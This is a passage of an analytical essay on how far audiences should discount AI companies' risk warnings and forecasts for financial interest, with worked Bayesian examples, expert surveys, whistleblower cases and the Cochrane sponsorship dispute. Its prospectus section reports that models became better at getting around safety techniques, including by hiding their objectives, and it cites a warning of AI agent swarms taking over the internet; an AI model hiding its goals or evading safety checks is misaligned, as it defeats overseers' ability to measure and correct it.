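An audience that can't tell whether a warning serves the developer's interest should discount it less than a promise, unless every promoter would give such a warning, in which case the two deserve the same discount. If no promoter would, the warning is a statement against interest and deserves no discount for motive.

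If danger sells, denials deserve more weight than warnings, because a company that says its systems are safe is giving up good publicity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, both opposed a coordinated slowdown. If all AI warnings are marketing, it is unclear why these two companies did not want the same marketing. Burry's answer is that a slowdown helps only the leaders. But this explains Musk's support less well, because his AI company is still trying to catch up, and it doesn't explain why a chip maker would turn down free advertising for its customers.

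### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Even if everyone is sincere, an estimate like Hubinger's might be worth very little. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She also wrote that predictions of an AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". In one 2023 study, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts estimated a 0.38 percent chance that AI would make humans extinct by the end of the century.

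The first figure is about 80 times the second. The first study's question allowed an extra century and did not require everyone to die, which explains part of the gap, but a large disagreement probably remains. Big Technology also points out that a percentage makes a guess look like the result of a calculation.

This objection is about competence, so it applies equally to people with no financial stake. It also applies to reassuring estimates, because someone who knows nothing about the risk has no basis for saying 0.1 percent either. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she evidently doesn't consider all the guesses equally uninformative.

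An audience that accepts her objection should give such estimates little weight, but even that can matter when the audience's own estimate is low. Suppose a reader starts at 1 percent and gives Hubinger's 10 percent a tenth of the weight, using a geometric mean of the odds because the estimates are so far apart. The reader's new estimate is about 1.3 percent. With a quarter of the weight, it is 1.8 percent. Neither change depends on how honest the reader thinks Hubinger is, and discounting again because he works at Anthropic would hardly alter the result.

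Véliz also worries that frightened people will hand power to companies that promise to protect them. That may be a good reason to publicise such estimates less, but it doesn't affect whether they are correct.

### Experts without an AI company

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to the critics that stories about a corporate plot are "clearly false". His first argument is that experts who don't work for AI companies are just as worried as those who do. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

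A good way to measure the effect of a financial interest is to compare people who have one with people who don't. Michaely and Womack did this with stock analysts and found a large gap. For AI risk forecasts, the gap looks small. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, Hubinger says more than 10, and about half of the surveyed researchers fall in the same range. If company leaders were inflating their estimates for profit, we would expect those estimates to be further from the academics'. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also by Grace and colleagues, puts the share of worried academics between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

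Alexander also cites the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that it would destroy humanity. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried. This is the reverse of what the marketing theory predicts, since the one with a company to promote is the one who denies the danger. But three people are a very small sample, and LeCun may have founded his company partly because he wasn't worried.

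Most of these outsiders don't depend on the companies' share prices, which is enough to answer the claim that the warnings are only a sales technique. But their judgments about the danger itself are much less independent, because they read the same papers, attend the same conferences and follow the same public test results, so they could share a mistake. Hinton worked at Google until the year he began his warnings. Several of Alexander's other examples, such as Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, formed their views partly at OpenAI. Academics in AI may also benefit when the public thinks their field is important.

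Forecasters from outside the field seem far less worried, judging by the figure of 0.38 percent. They may know too little about AI, or the people who choose to study AI may start out expecting it to be unusually powerful. Alexander's survey can't show which explanation is right, because it covered only AI researchers. His comparison therefore removes most of the reason to discount the warnings for commercial interest, but it doesn't settle whether the whole field is wrong.

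### Beliefs that are older than the companies

Alexander also argues that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. In October 2013, Amodei, who did not work in technology at the time, took part in a long written debate about how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked governments to regulate it.

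Amodei's call for a slowdown also has a history. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety, because he feared a race in which they would neglect it. OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, so he is unlikely to have invented the idea in 2026 to help a share sale.

The evidence is weaker for Altman, because ten months is not long and he may already have been thinking about a company. He also wrote in 2015 that good regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", which is much the same advantage critics now accuse AI companies of seeking.

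Developers who believed in a danger early on may still have an incentive to warn about it at a particular time. Olson noted in April 2026 that Altman, who had warned of existential risk in 2023, had moved on to jobs and cybersecurity. By September Altman supported Amodei's call for caution. His private opinion may have stayed the same while the advantages of expressing it changed. A sudden increase in warnings therefore deserves more distrust than the belief behind them.

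Even if founders believed in the danger before they started their companies, selection can explain why so many of them believe in it, without any dishonesty. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 technologists in 2013 think AI will become extremely powerful and dangerous. People who expect a technology to be that important have more reason to work on it, so suppose also that 10 percent of them later start AI companies, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. That gives 10 founders who are worried and between 4 and 5 who are not, so about 69 percent of founders believe in the danger, although only 10 percent of technologists do. That share would be the same whether or not the danger was real.

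A reader should therefore treat ten worried founders as roughly one opinion, like the optimistic founders in the first section. The same filter could produce both errors, because a person who overestimates how quickly AI will improve is likely to expect both large profits and large dangers. If readers have concluded from a developer's record that its timelines are too early, they should also expect any danger that depends on the same capabilities to arrive later than the developer says, which makes it less urgent but no less serious.

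### Would it be a foolish plot?

Alexander also argued that if the warnings were a corporate plot, it would be an incredibly stupid one. As Big Technology pointed out in September, AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians were using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations.

Some of those drawbacks have since appeared. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that several groups went to court in November to block the development of the most advanced models, and that their lawsuit cites comments by Amodei and Musk about the destruction of civilisation. A company may gain by sounding powerful, but it also gives its opponents statements to quote against it. But Meta is a defendant too, although Zuckerberg opposed the slowdown,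 so staying quiet would not have protected a company from being sued.

The warnings did not scare investors away. Anthropic sold shares on 18 November at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, and raised a record $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price ended the first day of trading at just over $97. Burry could take this as a sign that warnings of danger help sell shares. But *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives another reason to buy, a rise in Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026. Someone could also argue that the warnings cost Anthropic half a trillion dollars, because the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October. Nobody can separate the effect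 of the warnings from everything else that affected AI shares that autumn.

Burry suggested in September that planned share sales were falling behind schedule and that companies were using caution as an excuse. This fits OpenAI, since Altman had said the company would not go public in 2026 because of its work on safety. But Anthropic went ahead with its share sale about two months later.

The word "plot" also makes Alexander's task too easy, because a company can benefit from fear without planning to frighten people. Its executives may be sincerely worried and still talk about the worry more often when it helps them. Tom's Guide similarly concluded that a company can believe its warnings and benefit financially from them. A reader who accepts this has no reason to accuse anyone of lying, but still has some reason to give less weight to how loudly and how often a company warns.

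### Warnings in a prospectus

In October, Anthropic repeated its warning in the prospectus for the share sale, where false statements can have legal consequences. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Investors can sue a company over a risk it left out, so companies have a reason to list every danger they can think of, even when a warning looks like a statement against interest. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A company might therefore include the sentence about existential risk whether it was reporting honestly or promoting itself. Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's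 prospectus, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, but length alone may show only that Anthropic's lawyers were careful.

The more specific passages are better evidence. Anthropic discloses in the prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic is in a position to know these things, and they do little to make its product attractive. Nolan also reports a warning that the insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

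### Who gains from saying what

A single discount for "the AI industry" would be wrong for most of the people in this dispute, because they stand to gain and lose different things.

| Speaker | Possible gain if people believe the speaker | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who warns | A reputation for powerful products; rules that burden smaller rivals | Lawsuits, stricter rules, nervous customers |
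| Employee with shares who warns | A higher share price, if investors hear "dangerous" as "powerful" | A lower price if they don't; trouble at work |
| Employee who resigns before receiving shares | Attention; a career as a critic | The shares and the salary |
| Rival who denies the danger | Freedom to keep building or selling | Reputation, if a disaster follows |
| Investor who calls the warnings hype | A following; profit, if he has bet against AI companies | Reputation, if the danger is real |

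These interests also depend on when people can sell their shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, while the co-founders may have to wait up to a year. Brief excitement in November would therefore have helped employees who sold at once more than it helped Amodei personally, though it also helped the company raise cash.

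The same speaker can also have different incentives for different statements. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent implies that AI will soon be extraordinarily capable, which an employee with shares might like investors to believe. His admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence doesn't flatter the company in any obvious way, and it concerns his own job, so he ought to know. The audience should accept the admission almost at face value and treat the percentage as an informed person's guess.

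Coxon's resignation was a costly signal, an action too expensive for most people who don't believe what they are saying. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with people who left before him, most of whom stayed until they had received their stock.

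To see why timing matters, suppose an audience thinks a whistleblower is equally likely to be sincerely alarmed or seeking attention. If alarmed employees are 20 times as likely as attention-seekers to resign before their shares arrive, resigning then raises the probability that he is sincere to 95 percent. If they are only four times as likely to resign afterwards, a later resignation raises it to 80 percent. These ratios are invented, and how much Coxon really gave up is uncertain. He still holds shares in OpenAI, and Big Technology points out that critics of AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. But he could not have counted on his post getting more than 115 million views.

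He also weakened his own story by telling Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that its fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive. Such concessions are normally a good sign, because someone who only wanted to cause alarm would leave them out. But Olson's point about admitted weaknesses applies to whistleblowers too, so the concessions can't settle the matter alone.

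But a warning that requires a sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere. Suppose 5,000 people work on the most advanced AI systems and one in 1,000 would quit in alarm even if the danger were small. We should then expect five sincere resignations even without serious danger, and the public would hear about those five but not the 4,995 who stayed. Alexander mentions dozens of researchers who have left to warn the public. Dozens of resignations are much better evidence than one, but nobody knows how many to expect if the danger is small.

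Coxon's report about his colleagues may be more useful than his own fears. He said that many executives and senior researchers sound more moderate in the press than in private. If so, their public warnings understate what they believe, and discounting those warnings would move the audience further from it. Morris's model of honest advisers who hold back would explain this difference. Hubinger's public reply supports part of Coxon's account, because he agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. They could sincerely believe this and be wrong.

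### Two warnings with known sequels

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Olson writes that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

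In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software, including operating systems and browsers. It gave access to a few approved companies, including Apple and Amazon (a large investor in Anthropic), so that they could repair their systems first. Olson suspected a marketing strategy here too, though she called the evidence unsettling and said that outsiders could hardly judge the claims without access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that did have access, tested the model and found it better than earlier ones at simulated cyberattacks, although the simulated networks lacked the active defenders that a real target might have.

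Suppose an audience thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If it is reliable, its warnings about its own models are right 80 percent of the time, and if it is unreliable, they are right 40 percent of the time. A wrong warning lowers the probability that the developer is reliable from 50 to 25 percent, while a right one raises it to 67 percent. GPT-2 should therefore have lowered the audience's trust in OpenAI somewhat, and Mythos should have raised its trust in Anthropic somewhat. Neither case should settle the audience's opinion of either company, and one company's result is fairly weak evidence about the other.

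Even 25 percent may be too harsh on OpenAI. It warned that people might misuse GPT-2, which could be true even if nobody did, and a careful company will sometimes hold back a product that turns out to be harmless. The delay doesn't explain the lack of misuse well, because the full model stayed available after its release and the feared wave of misuse still didn't come.

Anthropic's claim was also easier to check than OpenAI's. Anthropic described what its model could already do, and an outside body could test that within weeks. OpenAI's warning was about what other people would do with a model after its release, which no test could have settled in advance. The Institute's result therefore removes nearly all of the discount on the claim that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. It removes less of the discount on the claim that releasing the model would have been too dangerous,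 since that also depends on how quickly defenders repair their software. A warning of extinction needs a larger discount for competence than either claim, because it concerns both what future systems will be able to do and what will happen once they can do it.

Two warnings from September 2026 will be easier to check than most. Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, and Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Both warnings include a timeline, so an audience that has learned to add some delay to developers' dates should do so here. If the internet is still working normally in September 2027, that alone won't show that Amodei was wrong, because he warned of a capability, not an attack. Outside testers could look for the capability in a simulation, as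 the Institute did with Mythos.

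## When does a correction for bias count the same discount twice?

A correction for bias counts a discount twice when it removes an error that somebody has already removed. In an illustrative example, a developer forecasts a capability in 3 years, his past forecasts have been 4 years too early on average, and his audience had expected to wait 12 years. If the audience adds 4 years to his forecast and then averages it with its own estimate, giving the corrected forecast 70% of the weight, it arrives at about 8.5 years. If it adds the 4 years again before averaging, it arrives at about 11.3.

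| Times the audience adds 4 years | How it reads "3 years" | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 5.8 years |
| Once | 7 years | 8.5 years |
| Twice | 11 years | 11.3 years |
| Three times | 15 years | 14.1 years |

The second correction removes about four fifths of the effect his forecast should have had. After a third, hearing him promise an early arrival makes the audience expect a longer wait than if he had said nothing.

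Readers who start from someone else's estimate can go wrong faster. Suppose analysts have already corrected the developer's forecast for bias and published a consensus of 8.5 years. A reader who distrusts him adds 4 years and gets 12.5, which is later than the 12 years she would have believed without hearing from him at all. Even if she were right that his forecast was 4 years too early, and the analysts had taken it at face value, she should have added only 69 percent of 4 years, or about 2.8, because his forecast has a weight of 69 percent in the consensus.

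### Surveys, markets and averages

Most people get AI developers' forecasts indirectly, through an analyst, a survey of experts or a share price. Any of these may already include a discount for bias. Before adding another, a reader needs to know whose opinions went into the figure, and whether and how they were adjusted.

Watching the figure move doesn't answer this. If the developer changes his forecast from 3 years to 4, the analysts' consensus rises by about 0.7 years whether they add 4 years to everything he says or believe him completely. The movement shows how much weight they give him, but not whether they shift his dates. To find that out, the reader has to ask them or compare their own past forecasts with what happened. If their forecasts have not been too early on average, she should leave the consensus alone. (In Todd's scoring, most outsiders' forecasts had been too late.)

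Some surveys may include interested people and leave their answers uncorrected. Suppose four of a survey's twenty respondents are developers who forecast 3 years, and the other sixteen forecast 12. The average is 10.2 years. Adding 4 years to the developers' answers raises the average only to 11 and leaves the median at 12. Adding 4 years to the whole survey would also correct the other sixteen answers for a bias that nobody has found in them.

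A reader can also easily make the reverse mistake and count the developer's evidence twice. If she averages his corrected forecast of 7 years with the analysts' 8.5, she gets about 7.9, even after allowing for the consensus being less uncertain than her original 12. But the analysts had already used his evidence to reach 8.5.

### A measured bias includes its causes

Suppose a reader adds 4 years to a developer's forecast because of his record, and another 2 because he sells the product. If he was selling it when he made the earlier forecasts, the 4 years already include the effect of his interest.

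How much to add to a forecaster's average past miss to correct for his current interest depends on whether that interest has changed since he built up the record. Suppose he made half of his past forecasts as an academic and half as a chief executive, and that having a company to promote makes his predicted dates 2 years earlier. His average miss of 4 years then combines 3 years as an academic with 5 as an executive. His forecasts should now be corrected by 5 years, not by the 4-year average or by the 6 years that come from adding the full 2 to it.

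Two averages taken from the same record can overlap as well. Suppose that 24 past forecasts from AI companies divide as follows:

| Forecasts | Number | Average years too early |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range, made while raising money | 10 | 4 |
| Long-range, made at other times | 2 | 3 |
| Short-range, made while raising money | 2 | 2 |
| Short-range, made at other times | 10 | 1 |

The long-range forecasts were 3.8 years too early on average, and forecasts that companies made while raising money were 3.7 years too early. Adding these figures would correct a new long-range forecast from a company raising money by 7.5 years, although earlier forecasts of that kind were only 4 years too early. The sum counts much of the same error twice because both averages come mostly from the same ten forecasts. A reader can avoid this by looking up the error of past forecasts that share both features or,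 with a longer record, by estimating both effects in one regression.

British civil servants face this problem when they estimate the cost of public projects. In its guidance on optimism bias, a supplement to the Green Book on appraising public spending, the UK Treasury tells them to raise early estimates by a percentage based on how far similar projects overran. They can lower that percentage as they identify, cost and control particular risks.

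Suppose planners estimate that a tunnel will cost £100 million. Similar tunnels overran by 40 percent on average, and bad ground caused a quarter of the overrun. Engineers then study the site and add £10 million for bad ground. If the planners also add the full £40 million uplift for past overruns, their total is £150 million, which counts the bad ground twice. Removing bad ground from the uplift reduces it to £30 million and the total to £140 million.

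There is a good argument against reducing the uplift too readily. People who underestimate costs probably underestimate risks too, and a project team can make its budget look smaller by declaring a risk under control. The Treasury therefore wants evidence that the team has dealt with a risk before it reduces the uplift. If the engineers in the example had allowed only £4 million for bad ground, removing the whole £10 million from the uplift would have left a total of £134 million and brought back some of the original optimism. Removing only the £4 million they had added would have kept the total at £140 million.

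Readers may count the same discount twice when they correct an AI company's schedule. If the company says it has added six months for a chip shortage, and chip shortages explain part of its past delays, readers should check that the schedule includes those six months and then reduce their usual correction by up to six months.

### Checking the evidence and still distrusting the speaker

People distrust an interested source partly because they can't see the evidence it has. Once they have seen that evidence, they have less reason to discount what the source says.

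In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky makes the corresponding point about trust. A man hears a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist and thinks it 90 percent likely. He hears an equally surprising one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent and thinks it 10 percent likely. This is sensible because he has only their word for it. But when people explain their reasoning in detail, he can judge the reasoning. Yudkowsky argued that somebody who fully knows the arguments has very little left to learn from the speaker's authority. The same should be true of a speaker's bad reputation.

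In the yes-or-no model, when an executive whom the audience half trusts says yes without giving evidence, the audience's estimate rises from 20 to 27 percent. If she then publishes the test results behind her claim, and the audience repeats the tests and also gets a yes, its estimate should rise to 50 percent, the same as if it had trusted her completely. Tests that are right 80 percent of the time are equally informative whoever ran them first. If the audience goes back to 27 percent because she is selling something, it is discounting her claim for a deception that it has already ruled out.

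Most checks are less thorough than that. Suppose a promoter would fake her results whenever the real ones were unfavourable, and the audience's check would catch a fake three times in four. If her results pass, the estimate should be about 41 percent. The check has removed more than half of the discount for motive, and the remaining discount of 9 points is a reasonable allowance for fakes the check misses.

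A reader can check for double-counting by imagining that the same evidence came from a stranger with nothing to gain. If her estimate would rise, she should be able to name what she hasn't checked. Often she can. For example, the company may have run twelve tests and published only four, or it may be the only one with access to the model. She may also lack the skill to find a subtle flaw, and then the speaker's competence and motives still matter. If she can't name anything, she is probably discounting the same defect twice.

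### The Cochrane dispute over funding

Medical researchers have argued in detail about whether reviewers who already check a clinical trial's methods for bias should also mark the trial down because a drug company paid for it. Cochrane, the network that reviews medical evidence, gives its reviewers a tool for judging whether a trial's methods could have biased its result. In 2013 the tool covered six possible sources of bias, such as poor blinding (letting people know who received the treatment), and reviewers rated the risk from each as low, unclear or high.

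Roseman, Turner and colleagues (2012) recount in *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews* that Cochrane let reviewers count sponsorship as a risk of bias in the 2008 edition of its handbook, then told them not to in the 2011 edition. Reviewers' practice was inconsistent too. Of 151 Cochrane reviews of drugs published in 2010, only 46 named the funder of any trial they covered, and 28 of those did so as part of the bias assessment.

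Lisa Bero wanted funding to be a standard item. The *Appendices* to *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* quote her five reasons:

- Funding fits the definition of a bias.
- Studies have found that it is associated with biased results.
- The existing items don't capture that bias.
- Risks of bias can overlap, so overlap is no reason to leave one out.
- Funding may bias results even when industry paid for every study, so that there are no independent ones to compare.

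She thought her opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly.

Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that industry trials are usually run by experienced professionals who follow detailed procedures, and that there was little evidence of worse methods or more fraud. He attributed the problem mainly to companies' failure to publish some outcomes and some entire studies, and to their choice of comparison drug. Marking down an industry trial for its funding does not correct any of these problems.

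Sterne's main example was the painkiller Vioxx. Its maker, Merck, funded the VIGOR trial, which compared it with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx were five times as likely to have a heart attack as patients on naproxen. The researchers, who all worked for Merck or had financial ties to it, wrote that this was consistent with naproxen protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its effects on the heart, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne concluded that the danger had been visible in the published results.

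A flat penalty for funding would have wrongly reduced confidence in the heart attack data, which were Merck's own evidence that its drug was dangerous. Only the naproxen explanation deserved a discount for Merck's financial interest.

Sterne made a similar point about the flu drug Tamiflu. Unfavourable trials were almost certainly missing, which biased the average of the published trials even if each of them was sound. He therefore saw little sense in calling the published trials themselves biased. He wanted reviewers to report conflicts of interest routinely and, where a company had produced most of the evidence, to search especially hard for unpublished results.

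Roseman, Bero and colleagues had already answered the charge of double counting. They pointed out that reviewers don't add up the ratings, so an extra item can't deduct the same points twice. They also thought a company's involvement could affect a trial in ways the other items missed.

Some reviewers rate a whole trial high-risk if any single item is high-risk. Under that rule, a funding item can't count anything twice, because a trial already rated high-risk can't be rated any worse. But the funding item would put every industry trial in the worst category, however good its methods. In Hartling's evaluation of the tool, also in the *Appendices*, 99 percent of one sample of trials were already at high or unclear risk overall, so another item might have done little to separate good trials from bad.

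Later evidence supports Bero on the main factual question. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 with Bero as a co-author, extended the earlier review from 48 papers to 75. It found that industry-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that a product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard measures of method, and better on blinding, so correcting for those measures would not remove the effect of sponsorship.

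This doesn't refute Sterne's argument, because the remaining difference may come from the sources he named. The review found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes, but he had warned that reviewers judge that item unreliably and often rate it "unclear". Companies may also test more promising products. The review did find that conclusions agreed less often with the studies' own results in industry-sponsored studies than in other studies, so a reader who relies on the results and ignores the conclusions has already removed that part of the bias.

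Cochrane has since adopted a position between these two. In its standards, it now asks reviewers to consider whether a trial raises "notable concern about conflicts of interest", and how a conflict could have affected the trial's design, its result or the combined evidence. According to Cochrane training slides (2022), the current tool has five fixed items, and reviewers examine funding separately and use what they learn to rate those items. They thus use funding to decide where to look for defects, and mark the trial down for the defects they find.

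Readers of AI companies' test results could work in the same way. They might first ask who chose the tests, which older model the company used for comparison and whether it published every result. A general discount because the company ran the tests would then cover only what readers couldn't find out.

### When the source expects a discount

The developer's audience adds 4 years to his dates, and he may know it. If he privately expects 7 years, he can say 3, and the audience will correctly infer that he expects 7. But if he candidly says 7, the audience takes him to expect 11, and its own estimate becomes 11.3 years, the same as if it had corrected his usual forecast twice.

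Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analyses a model of this kind. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, wants the receiver to think it is higher, and faces a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and adjusts, so she is not systematically deceived. If a sender told the truth, the receiver would still adjust and would think the number lower than it is. Exaggeration nearly disappears when the penalty is very large, but when it is small, many senders make the highest claims.

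This crowding makes a fixed correction for bias inaccurate. Suppose every developer takes 4 years off his private estimate, but nobody can promise anything sooner than "this year". Developers who expect 1, 2, 3 or 4 years will all say "this year". An audience that adds 4 years will read every one of them as 4, although their average is 2.5 if each estimate is equally common. The boldest claims therefore need a smaller correction than the rest. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) studied a model with no such limit, so the sender can always exaggerate a little more. According to Kartik, the receiver can then work out the truth exactly, even when lying has very little downside for the sender.

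A source can also tone down its claims. Suppose that after some embarrassing delays, the developer starts saying 5 years, though he hasn't changed his mind. He has made half the correction himself, so the audience should add only 2 years and arrive at 7 as before. If it adds its usual 4, it reads his forecast as 9 years and ends up at 9.9.

To decide how much to add to a forecaster's date, the audience needs a record of public statements he made when he expected a similar discount. A bias measured from those statements already includes any adjustment he made for the audience's discount, so adding more because "he knows we don't believe him" would count it twice. If his habits change, a correction based on the old record will be too large or too small. A sudden change in his date is ambiguous, since he may have become more cautious or received bad news. Checking whether his company's plans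 also changed can help distinguish the two. If he now says 5 years but the company is still hiring and building for 3, he has probably toned down his public forecast.

### One miss, two adjustments

When a source's predicted date passes without the event, that is a reason to move its next predicted date later and also to give that prediction less weight. Making both adjustments is legitimate if each accounts for a different part of the error.

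With 4 years of bias and 4 years of noise, the developer's average squared error is 32, with 16 coming from each. Subtracting the bias removes the first 16, so a reader who has done this should use only the remaining 16 to set the weight on his forecast. If she uses the full 32, she counts the bias twice, which lowers his weight from 69 to 53 percent and moves her estimate from 8.5 years to 9.4.

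So the square of the shift plus the square of the scatter should not exceed the average squared miss. The earlier example's extra allowance for an uncertain bias doesn't break this rule, because it covers possible error in the average itself.

The mistake can be larger after a single miss. Suppose a reader knows only that developers' biases average 2 years, with a standard deviation of 2, and that their scatter is 4 years. She would read a new developer's "3 years" as 5, which would move her own estimate from 12 years to 7.5. She then learns that his one earlier forecast was 8 years too early. Using Bayes' rule, she attributes most of this miss to chance and raises her estimate of his bias only from 2 to 3.2 years, so her estimate of the date becomes 8.2 years. The weight on his forecast rises slightly, from 64 to 65 percent, because she now knows a little more about his bias.

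If she makes the two adjustments separately, she may shift his date by the full 8 years and also use the same 8 years as the size of the scatter in his forecasts. His "3 years" then becomes 11, with a weight of 36 percent, and her estimate is 11.6, so one late forecast has left him with almost no influence on it.

These figures assume she knows the scatter in advance. If she doesn't, an 8-year miss should also raise her estimate of his scatter, and she may be right to give his forecasts less weight. She still has to estimate the bias and the scatter together, because the more of the miss she attributes to one, the less she can attribute to the other.

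### Implausible claims

When somebody says something hard to believe, people doubt both the claim and the speaker. Both doubts can be correct, but they come from the same calculation, so using one as a reason to increase the other counts part of the discount twice.

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann model the truth of a claim and the reliability of its source as two unknowns, and a single report changes the probabilities of both. In their model, an unreliable source makes the claim with the same probability whether or not the claim is true. Trust in the source falls after the report if the claim's prior probability was lower than the probability that an unreliable source would make it.

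The executive's yes, for example, raised the estimated probability of her claim from 20 to 27 percent and lowered the probability that she is honest from 50 to 24 percent. Suppose a reader then decides that the estimate for the claim should be below 27 percent because she is probably a promoter. He reruns the calculation from 20 percent, with 24 percent for her honesty, and gets 23 percent. But the 27 percent already accounted for how likely someone who says yes is to be a promoter. He has counted the claim's implausibility twice, first to lower his trust in her and then, together with that lower trust, to reduce the claim's probability again.

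His 23 percent would be right for her next claim if that claim were unrelated to this one and also had a prior of 20 percent. The loss of trust applies to new statements and should not be applied to the statement that caused it.

The second pass removes more of the effect when the claim seemed less likely at the outset. One correct update raises a prior of 5 percent to 7.3 percent. Repeating the calculation with the reduced trust gives 5.6 percent, which leaves only about a quarter of the increase. Many people would put the chance of superintelligence within a few years at 5 percent or lower, and they are the most likely to treat the claim as proof that the speaker can't be serious.

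Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found in experiments, which weren't about AI, that people change their trust in a source without prompting, depending on how expected its claim is. That is reasonable in itself. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to compare ways of judging a source, including by later outcomes and by how well its claims match what the listener already believes. Judging by outcomes helps a reader whose prior belief is wrong, because discounting a source a second time for disagreeing with her would make her even less likely to trust the people who could correct her.

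### When a second correction is right

A second correction is right when it addresses a different defect. An executive may have a record of predicting events too early and may also publish only her best test results. Moving her dates later doesn't correct the selected results, so a reader should discount those separately when she uses them as evidence. But if she has always based her dates on selected results, her record already reflects the effect of that selection on her dates, and moving them again for the same reason would count the discount twice.

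An incomplete record can also justify a second correction. If some misses went unrecorded, a bias calculated from the known ones will be too small, much as the phone seller's public score in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model overstates her honesty.

A reader can also check whether a source's errors still depend on its interest after the first correction. Suppose a developer's twenty forecasts were too early by an average of 4 years, and she has added 4 years to each. The ten that he made while raising money are still 1.5 years too early on average, and the other ten are now 1.5 years too late. She should add 5.5 years in total to forecasts that he makes while raising money and 2.5 to the rest. This second correction makes some forecasts later and others earlier, whereas general distrust of people with something to sell would not suggest making any earlier. If the errors have a scatter of 4 years,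 a difference of 3 years between two groups of ten could still be chance, so she might apply only part of the second correction. If the corrected forecasts were all too early by about the same amount, the first correction would have been too small.

Worrying about double counting can lead to the opposite mistake of assuming that someone else has already applied the discount. A journalist may print an executive's forecast of "3 years" because readers know that executives exaggerate, while readers assume that the newspaper would have challenged an unrealistic date, so nobody discounts the forecast. Similarly, an investor may trust a share price because they assume professionals have allowed for the hype, although some of those professionals may be relying on the price too.

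A reader who doesn't know whether a consensus of 8.5 years already includes a correction for the developer's bias should ask the analysts. If that isn't possible, the reader can average the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If the analysts corrected the developer's forecast, the best estimate is 8.5 years. If they took it at face value and gave it a weight of 69 percent, the best estimate is 11.3. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should estimate 9.9 years, and one who is 90 percent sure that the analysts corrected the forecast should estimate about 8.8.

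## What can an audience do besides discounting?

An audience usually wants a forecast to help it decide something, and the right decision may be the same however much it discounts the forecast. If the discount would change the decision, the audience can often find evidence that depends less on the forecaster's honesty.

### When the discount doesn't change the decision

Under the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting, people should take a precaution if the probability of the event is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

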